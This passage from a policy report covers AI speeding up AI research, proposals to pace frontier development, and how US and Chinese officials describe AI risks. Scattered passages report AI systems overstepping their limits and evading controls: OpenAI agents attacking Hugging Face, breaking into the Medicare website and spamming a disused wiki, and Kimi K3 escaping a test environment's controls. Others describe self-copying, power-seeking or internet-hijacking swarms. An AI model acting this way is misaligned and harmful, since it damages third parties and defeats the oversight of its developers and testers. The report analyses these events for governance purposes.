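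Whitfill and Cunningham think a shortage of data, chips or experiments could make an acceleration fizzle out. They do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

### What Anthropic reported about its own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

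Anthropic says that eight times as much code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Such estimates are unreliable. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times faster. The true gain may still be large. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

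Tests with a fixed goal provide clearer evidence. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

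Choosing what to study is harder for AI. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. A separate model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. AI was therefore becoming useful for correcting researchers' mistakes, but it still made worse choices than researchers at their best.

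The gains also made code review the bottleneck, because engineers were producing so much code, and staff had more ideas than they could pursue. One employee described days when everything broke and they realised they no longer knew what they had been doing. A company could speed up review by letting AI do more of it, but its staff would then understand less of what they were building. Anthropic warns that if models built their own successors, today's rare cases of misbehaviour could grow more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control.

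### What outside evaluators found

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

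The estimate is uncertain because it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check all of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

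Even a doubling of speed would not show that development was running away. If capability used to double every 12 months and now doubles every six, progress is still accelerating only if the next doubling takes less than six months. An analysis by Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The best fit was two straight lines, showing a steady pace followed by a faster steady pace, rather than a curve that keeps getting steeper.

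Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which applies when AI makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI was contributing much. The company had told prospective shareholders only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

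A threshold is useful only if someone notices when a model crosses it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, which may make it harder to notice when a model crosses a threshold.

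### Why a company that wants to slow down may not

Suppose one laboratory is two months ahead of another and wants to spend an extra three months testing its next model. If it waits alone, it ends up a month behind. If both wait three months, it keeps its lead and both models are safer. Each might prefer that both wait, but neither can safely wait without knowing whether the other will. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each act in their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Governments have a similar problem with rival states.

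Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and their price had fallen below the offer price by the end of the month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company then adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The difference suggests that the company did not think it could wait that long unless its competitors did too.

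Competition does not always lower standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then often became more interested in those practices. This can work for a practice that attracts staff and requires little sacrifice, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up three months in a race where a two-month lead matters.

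### Proposals to pace development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement, most of which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development across the whole frontier. The Decoder notes that it asks only for the ability to slow development, not for a pause, and that its signatories disagree with one another. This request is easier to support than a slowdown, but it leaves open who would decide to slow development, and when.

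In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for a slowdown because of AI's growing role in building AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for a slowdown.

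Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak then to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can now study models that deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument for delay than a general call for more time, but it depends on companies using the time for safety research.

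His November essay turned the idea into an outline of a law. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, explains that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks before training or internal use as well as before release, and government or licensed testers could block either step. Companies would have to admit outside evaluators, wait before using a much stronger model to build the next, and stop at set levels of capability until their safeguards caught up.

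The 60-to-90-day wait directly slows the feedback loop. If each doubling in the accelerating example produces one new model, and all capability research stops during the wait, the first ten doublings take about 54 months with no wait, 58 with a 14-day wait after each, and 83 with a 90-day wait. The longer wait would also give testers three months with each model, however short the doublings became. In practice the delay would be smaller, because people and older models would continue the research.

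Anthropic allows safety and security research with each new model during a 14-day wait. It also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that the 14-day wait is almost worthless, because even if Claude took six more generations to reach a dangerous level, the waits would add only 84 days. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop.

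On November 30, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

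Such limits require a way to measure a model's ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate, and it remains useful after models can answer the hardest questions on many other tests.

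Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make an agent far more effective without improving its predictions of text. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore slow progress in text prediction while dangerous abilities kept growing.

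### The case against pacing

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was trying to shape the rules to benefit itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). A law that costs $50 million a year to comply with would take 0.5% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion, but a quarter of the budget of one that spends $200 million. Exempting companies far from the frontier helps small firms only until they become good enough to threaten the leaders. Delaying every company equally also preserves their ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. For this reason, competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help.

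These are good reasons to keep the leading companies from writing the rules by themselves, but they do not show that the danger is invented, since a company can benefit from a rule that is also needed. Anthropic's plan would also burden Anthropic, for example by subjecting it to evaluators who can report what they find. Few others have taken up the plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside the company.

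In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the assumption that capability leads quickly to power. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. Inventors have to turn a new method into reliable products, and organisations then have to change how they work, which can take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the jobs around them. On this view, perfecting the model is only one of many ways to keep control. Others include audits, access limits and safety cut-outs, which companies have good commercial reasons to use. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than restrict AI to a few developers, because restriction would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those few.

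Delaying AI also harms people. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If slowing AI by a year delayed those cures by a year, the number of additional deaths could be enormous, and those deaths would be certain, unlike a future loss of control.

Slow adoption across the economy supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and Federal Reserve staff found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The argument is weakest for AI companies themselves, which don't have to persuade a customer, retrain a distant workforce or wait for a regulator before using their own models. At Anthropic, AI's share of new code went from almost nothing to more than 80% in about 15 months. The companies that build AI could therefore move very fast even if the wider economy adopts it slowly.

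### Why the speed matters to the economy

Rapid development would leave governments little time to make rules. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes a year, and lawmakers begin drafting a law after the second doubling and pass it three years later. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, capability doubles two more times before the law passes. If each takes 20% less time, capability doubles 12 more times, and the systems in use are by then thousands of times as capable as those the law was written for.

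Workers adjust slowly too. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who has long doubted that AI will bring large productivity gains, expects it to displace about 10% of jobs within a decade (Guggenheim, 2026, in *AI & Tech Brief*). In the United States, that would be roughly 16 million jobs, or 1.6 million a year. American employers already lay off or dismiss about 20 million people a year, so this would add about 8%. If the same losses came in two years, they would add 40%. Many people would be looking for work at once, and someone who began a three-year retraining course when the losses started would still be studying when they ended.

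Lenders commit money for even longer. A bank that makes a ten-year loan to an outsourcing company expects the company's customers to keep paying for most of that time. If agents forced the company to halve its prices in the third year, the company might be unable to repay. A bank can absorb a few such losses, but if AI made the same kind of work cheap everywhere at once, many borrowers would default together, including some that had planned sensibly for slower change.

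## How have governments described these risks?

Governments rarely describe AI as a danger to the whole economy. American officials talk mostly about staying ahead of China and keeping powerful models away from criminals. Chinese officials talk about keeping AI under human control while developing it quickly. Both governments accept that they share some dangers, but they have been vague about which ones.

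The weight of a statement depends on who made it. A president or ministry spokesperson can state a government's position, and a regulator can issue rules for companies. An article in a party journal has the editors' approval but may not be policy. A professor's essay gives only the professor's view, even if a state newspaper prints it.

### Bessent's "shared risks"

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would draw up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Bessent called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI. Bessent did not think there would be talks if China were ahead. He also planned to put American practices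 and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world".

American companies also led in 2025, when the two governments held no formal AI talks, so an American lead doesn't explain why the talks resumed in 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says that officials had met in Geneva in May 2024, but a second round never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office. Mythos, the Anthropic model that worried the banks, is a likelier reason the talks resumed. Lawder reports that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt markets and the global financial system.

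Being ahead is also an odd condition for talks about danger. In a March 2026 comparison cited by the Fudan researchers, the best American model outperformed the best Chinese one by only 2.7%. If the United States talked only while it was ahead, it would stop talking just as Chinese models became able to do as much damage as its own.

Shortly before July 4, Bessent described AI to the Economic Club of New York only as a source of strength. In *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent at The Economic Club*, he lists it with semiconductors, shipbuilding and other industries as "the sources of national power" and adds that "America must lead in each of them". He asks whether supply chains could survive a cyberattack or a financial shock, but does not mention AI as a possible cause of either.

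Relations worsened later that month, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close in capability to the best American models. American officials accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and said that distillation was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*).

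On September 16, before talks with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Bessent used softer language, saying that the United States "remains the leader in AI" but was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks" and the "bifurcation of our two systems" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). "Bifurcation" probably refers to American and Chinese technology splitting into incompatible systems, which is at least as much a commercial worry as a safety one.

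The term "shared risks" is broader than the danger Bessent named in May. It could include an accident at an American or Chinese laboratory, which a protocol against criminals would not cover. Bessent did not say whether he meant to include such accidents, but he expected the talks to cover both closed and open-weight models. Open-weight models raise a separate problem because a company can't take one back once people have downloaded it.

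### Why a finance minister has the file

The administration seems to have chosen the treasury secretary as its negotiator because the talks were with China, not because it sees AI mainly as a threat to the financial system. The Fudan researchers point out that David Sacks finished his term as the White House's AI and crypto czar in March, and that the two countries' trade and economic teams were already discussing AI. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, were "the point guys on China". When the G20 met in North Carolina in September, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, not Bessent, led the discussions on AI.

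The choice still affects what the talks can achieve. Bessent said in May that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to make sure they repaired their software, and would move on to regional and community banks. He is therefore well placed to discuss an attack on payment systems, and his department would have to help contain the damage if one occurred.

He is less well placed to judge a new model. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities have much of the knowledge about frontier AI but governments have the power to act. A finance ministry can work out how long a bank would survive without Fedwire, but it has much less experience of judging whether a model has hidden something from its testers.

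The September talks also covered trade and rare earths, the metals needed for magnets and electronics. A broad agenda lets negotiators trade a concession on one subject for one on another. China might agree to report AI accidents, for example, if the United States lowered a tariff. But a government that obtained safety promises this way could lose them in the next tariff dispute.

Bessent cannot offer everything China wants. Lawder reports that when the United States cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, Bessent said he did not know about the approvals and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department. He does have influence over sanctions, so he both threatens Chinese AI companies and negotiates with their government about safety. Xiao advises both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks.

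The Chinese commentator Zhou (周, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), calls Bessent the core driver of American AI policy and writes that Bessent has pushed leading AI companies to discuss handing about 5% of their shares to a body chosen by the government. If the companies handed over the shares, the US government would profit from the growth of the companies whose dangers Bessent was discussing with China.

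### Trump on races, hoaxes and guardrails

Trump's statements have varied rather than moving steadily from dismissing the risks to accepting them. On his way home from Beijing in May, he said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to the Fudan researchers. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that on September 13 he played down calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

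In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A day later, he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

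These remarks are easier to reconcile if "guardrails" means limits on who can use powerful models and for what. Trump could support such limits while rejecting a slower pace of development and warnings of extinction. He has been consistent about the pace, never accepting in these remarks a slowdown that would end the United States' lead. But he has not said what the guardrails would be, so they could be anything from a shared list of banned uses to a promise to continue talks.

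The two governments also describe their common ground differently. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that, after the September summit in Washington, the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects" the change and "attaches importance" to it. That is less than a promise to use the term, so one government's summary of a meeting is weak evidence of what the other accepted.

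### Development and security in Chinese policy

Chinese leaders usually mention AI's dangers together with its benefits. The standard phrase is 统筹发展和安全, which means planning development and security together. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the phrase covers accidents as well as attacks and spying.

Wang (王, 2026), in *准确把握人工智能的发展逻辑与治理路径* ("Understanding the logic of AI's development and the path to governing it"), quotes Xi Jinping as wanting AI to run "both fast and steadily", like the legendary horse that could cover a thousand *li*, about 500 kilometres, in a day. The comparison implies that AI needs good controls more than slower development. It leaves out the case that worries advocates of pacing, in which AI is already moving too fast for any controls to work.

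Xi gave his fullest recent statement on July 17, 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He made four observations about governing AI, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). In Xiao's account, one was about safety, and in it Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, and asked countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He used almost the same words beside Trump in Washington on September 24.

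In March, a defence ministry spokesperson said that people must control all relevant weapon systems to prevent "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). For a weapon, human control could mean that an officer has to approve each strike. What it would mean for an AI company is much less clear. Xi did not say whether an agent may work while its owner sleeps, or whether a laboratory may let one model train the next.

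Chinese regulators had described loss of control in more detail before Xi took up the subject. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework published under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework does not rule out that a future AI could obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The regulator's 2025 version adds that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then linked loss of control to human survival.

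None of these statements calls for slower development. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, came closer than most officials before the May summit, when he urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, interprets his remark as a sign that China would discuss more than criminals' use of AI. Some Chinese scientists go further. The AI researcher Zeng Yi told the People's Daily (人民日报, 2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, that it would be better to slow down a little and build solid foundations for safety. His view is not policy, but its publication there suggests that people in China can publicly argue for slowing AI.

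### What China called "fear-mongering"

On September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance of AI. He was speaking after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

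Castillo and Chan report that Guo was answering a question about Dario Amodei's September essay. Without that context, his words sound like a denial that advanced AI is dangerous. In the essay, Amodei called for a slowdown, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, because a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Guo did not say which part he meant, but "confrontation and vicious competition" fits the chip restrictions much better than the call for a slowdown.

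That same weekend, on September 13, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Mythos could seriously threaten the country's critical information infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. Bessent had also worried about attacks on important systems in May, but he expected them to come from criminals and terrorists, while Chen was concerned about the American models themselves.

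Chinese commentators can take loss of control seriously and still use it to criticise the United States. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI that may run out of control?"), published a week after the Hugging Face attack became public, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) compared OpenAI's agents to a student who leaves the exam room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong called loss of control a real risk and blamed the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety. Zhong also criticised the European Union for regulating too strictly. The article appeared on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, but has no force as policy.

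### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

*Qiushi* itself printed a stronger warning on November 16. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of governing AI globally"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models "already show signs of escaping human constraints". The essay added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

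The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. The same paragraph covers faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and weapons that leave less time for decisions in war. Other parts discuss poor countries' lack of computing power and data, and governments that restrict exports in the name of security. The term Qing Yuan used, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, so it may not refer to the runaway feedback that English speakers mean by "intelligence explosion".

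Qing Yuan argues that countries should cooperate because such dangers cross borders quickly and no country can handle them alone, but would have rivals start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and use the results to build trust. That order makes sense if governments have many years to prepare. If an intelligence explosion is a real possibility, it might begin while they are still working on those subjects.

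How far the essay reflects the views of China's leaders is uncertain. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), published on *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) on November 27, reprinted the passage on risks with the sentence about human survival unchanged, so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake. The essay is good evidence that discussing this danger is now permitted in the party's top publications, but it does not commit any ministry to act.

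### China's rules for agents

China's rules on agents are more concrete than its statements about survival. In May 2026 the internet regulator issued joint guidelines on agents. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour, intervening when it occurs, and recovering from the damage. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside tampering with an agent's data. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

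Keeping the final say over an agent's actions is harder than it sounds. If an agent took 2,000 steps overnight, its owner would need more than five and a half hours to approve them all at ten seconds each. Most owners would instead approve the overall plan, or only the steps that involve spending money. Zhong Yan's commentary in July suggested something closer to this, with clear limits on what an agent may decide and a record of what it has done.

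Agents such as OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers, are difficult to control. A company that runs agents in its own data centre can shut them all down, but OpenClaw's developers cannot, because each copy runs on a user's machine with a model the user has chosen. Rules that depend on the developer to block bad behaviour therefore work best for agents that a company hosts. Users have to do most of the supervising of agents they run themselves.

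The guidelines also deal mainly with the relationship between an agent, its developer and its user. That would help with an agent that deletes a company's files, but less with thousands of agents that follow their instructions and all sell the same shares. Amodei has proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not. Its standards allow developers to hire outside assessors and provide for outside researchers to test open models.

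Chinese models need such tests as much as American ones. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the controls of a test environment in August. The environment was run by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Officials who blame loss of control on American policy now have to account for this case too.

### Europe, Britain and the G20

The European Union wrote some of these dangers into law earlier than most governments. The preamble to its AI Act, passed in 2024, mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and the risk that one event could start a "chain reaction" across a whole field of activity. Such a chain reaction is close to what economists call systemic risk, although the passage is not about swarms.

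In late 2026, European officials were more concerned about falling behind. Zhou reports that only 13% of EU businesses use AI, far below the American and Chinese figures. When EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on November 13, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe needed at least €500 billion to become technologically independent, according to Xinhua. At the end of the month, EUbusiness reported a warning from the EU's envoy for industrial AI that Europe would fall further behind unless it acted immediately. Falling behind is also an economic danger, but it differs from a market crash because Europe could avoid every AI accident and still end up paying American and Chinese companies for most of the AI it uses.

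British authorities have made the most direct link between AI agents and financial stability. The Bank of England has warned that agents could move deposits quickly if they all respond in the same way, and researchers describe correlated behaviour in almost the same terms. The Bank is a public authority with its own responsibilities, so it can give this warning without committing ministers to a position in talks with China.

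The clearest warning in the G20 was Andrew Bailey's August letter on cyber risk, which he wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board, not on behalf of member governments. Qing Yuan lists the G20 among several bodies that have issued declarations on AI, and complains that members discuss common rules at length without agreeing on them.

### Which dangers do officials name?

American and Chinese officials agree most clearly about criminals and terrorists. The table sorts the main statements by the danger they describe.

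| Danger | American officials | Chinese officials and party texts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a race | Bessent in May: keeping the lead is "of utmost importance"; Trump in September: "whoever wins AI, wins" | Objections to export controls and sanctions | EU envoy in November: Europe may fall further behind |
| Misuse by non-state actors | Bessent in May: a protocol to keep powerful models from them | Chair's statement at the World AI Conference in July | Britain's and the FSB's warnings about cyberattacks |
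| Financial disruption | Alarm in May that criminals could use Mythos against markets | Left mostly to scholars | Bank of England in November: agents could speed up withdrawals |
| Unemployment | Absent from Bessent's statements about the talks | AI Plus plan of August 2025: assess the risk to jobs | Little emphasis |
| Loss of control | Trump in September: fears of AI destroying humanity are a "hoax" | Regulator's frameworks of 2024 and 2025; Xi in July; *Qiushi* in November | The preamble to the EU's AI Act |

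Misuse is the easiest danger to agree on because neither government has to admit a fault or limit its own forces. The Fudan researchers observe that Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors shifted attention from military and intelligence rivalry to a threat that both sides could accept. Chinese scholars had been working on the same problem. The report *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Non-state actors' misuse of AI and its effect on international security"; Lu, Xiao and colleagues [鲁、肖], 2026) was published in March, after discussions with American and European experts in Munich. In July the chair's statement at the Shanghai conference called for cooperation against terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks that abuse AI.

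However, a protocol against terrorists would have done little about the summer's best-known incidents, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face and broke into the Medicare website were OpenAI's own and had not been stolen. The two governments might also disagree about who should write the protocol. aisafetychina reports that Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan, argued in May that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defined alone. Bessent's plan to spread American values through AI models could meet the same objection.

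Unemployment may be the safest subject for the Chinese and US governments to discuss. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University describes structural unemployment, in which people's skills no longer match the available jobs, as a common concern. Xiao suggests that the effects on work, along with education and child protection, could be the easiest area for showing goodwill. The governments could compare retraining schemes without revealing military secrets, though such talks would do little to prevent a sudden crisis.

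Chinese official texts discuss loss of control more explicitly than American ones. The Trump administration's June executive order and memorandum on AI security emphasise cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious users, according to Xiao's summary. China's frameworks describe an AI that copies itself and seeks power. This does not prove that China is more cautious, since it is also trying to put agents and smart devices into general use by 2027. Xiao notes that by September China had not publicly set out an agenda or specific aims for the dialogue, which left American officials to choose many of the topics.

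### Who talks about swarms and economic stability?

American and Chinese officials hardly ever mention agent swarms. None of the statements quoted here by Bessent, Trump, Xi or the two countries' ministries uses the word "swarm" for AI agents. The September warning that a swarm might take over the internet came from a company head, Amodei, rather than an official. Chinese officials and party writers do discuss autonomous agents, but as systems that someone must supervise individually. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, is an exception among ministers because he has answered questions about swarms directly.

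American officials who connect AI with financial stability are usually thinking of cyberattacks. The alarm over Mythos was about criminals who might break into banks, and the Treasury responded by having banks repair their software. Those repairs would not help if thousands of agents legally withdrew their owners' savings on the same afternoon. Qing Yuan's nearest economic example is also about software. The essay describes flaws in widely used open-source models that harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and blames incompatible disclosure rules for delaying the response.

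Analysts make the broader connection more often. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, warned in May that loss of control over AI could cause security problems in the nuclear, biological, information, financial and social domains. The newsletter aisafetychina, which summarises the essay, says that such expert views influence the debate in China but are not government policy. Fred Teng, who runs an institute in the United States that promotes relations with China, told the state newspaper China Daily that AI was now "an economic, security, governance and strategic stability issue". In the same article, he proposed that the Chinese and US governments align safety standards for models that could affect financial systems (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*).

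The official record shows that both governments fear criminals with powerful models and have agreed to discuss other risks. It does not show that they already treat AI as a common threat to their economies, though the scholarship alone could suggest this. Sun advises the two rivals to see themselves as "co-risk bearers", but they still mostly describe each other as competitors.

Finance officials may worry about more than they say in public, so their silence is only weak evidence that their departments haven't considered a risk. If a US treasury secretary announced that AI agents might empty the banks, some customers would move their money that day, so the secretary would have good reason to raise the subject privately with the banks and his Chinese counterpart first.

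## Do shared economic interests give rivals a reason to cooperate?

The argument for cooperation is that an AI disaster in either the United States or China would damage both economies. If AI agents emptied American banks, Chinese exporters' American customers would pay them late. American carmakers would run short of parts if an attack stopped Chinese factories. Two scholars cited by Tech Policy Press, S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, point out that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects. Each country therefore benefits when the other is careful with AI, even if the two governments agree on little else.

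Neither country can get this protection from its own rules. Khalid (2026) reports in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* that in spring 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents turned a disused German software wiki into a message board and posted there roughly 18,000 times. No Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in either incident, so no Chinese law could have prevented them. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser, adds finance to the common dangers, warning that AI-powered trading could crash a market that lacked adequate barriers.

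Still, rivals who face the same danger do not always act cautiously: the fishing companies emptied their lake. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when a common loss is large enough to change behaviour.

### A game with two states

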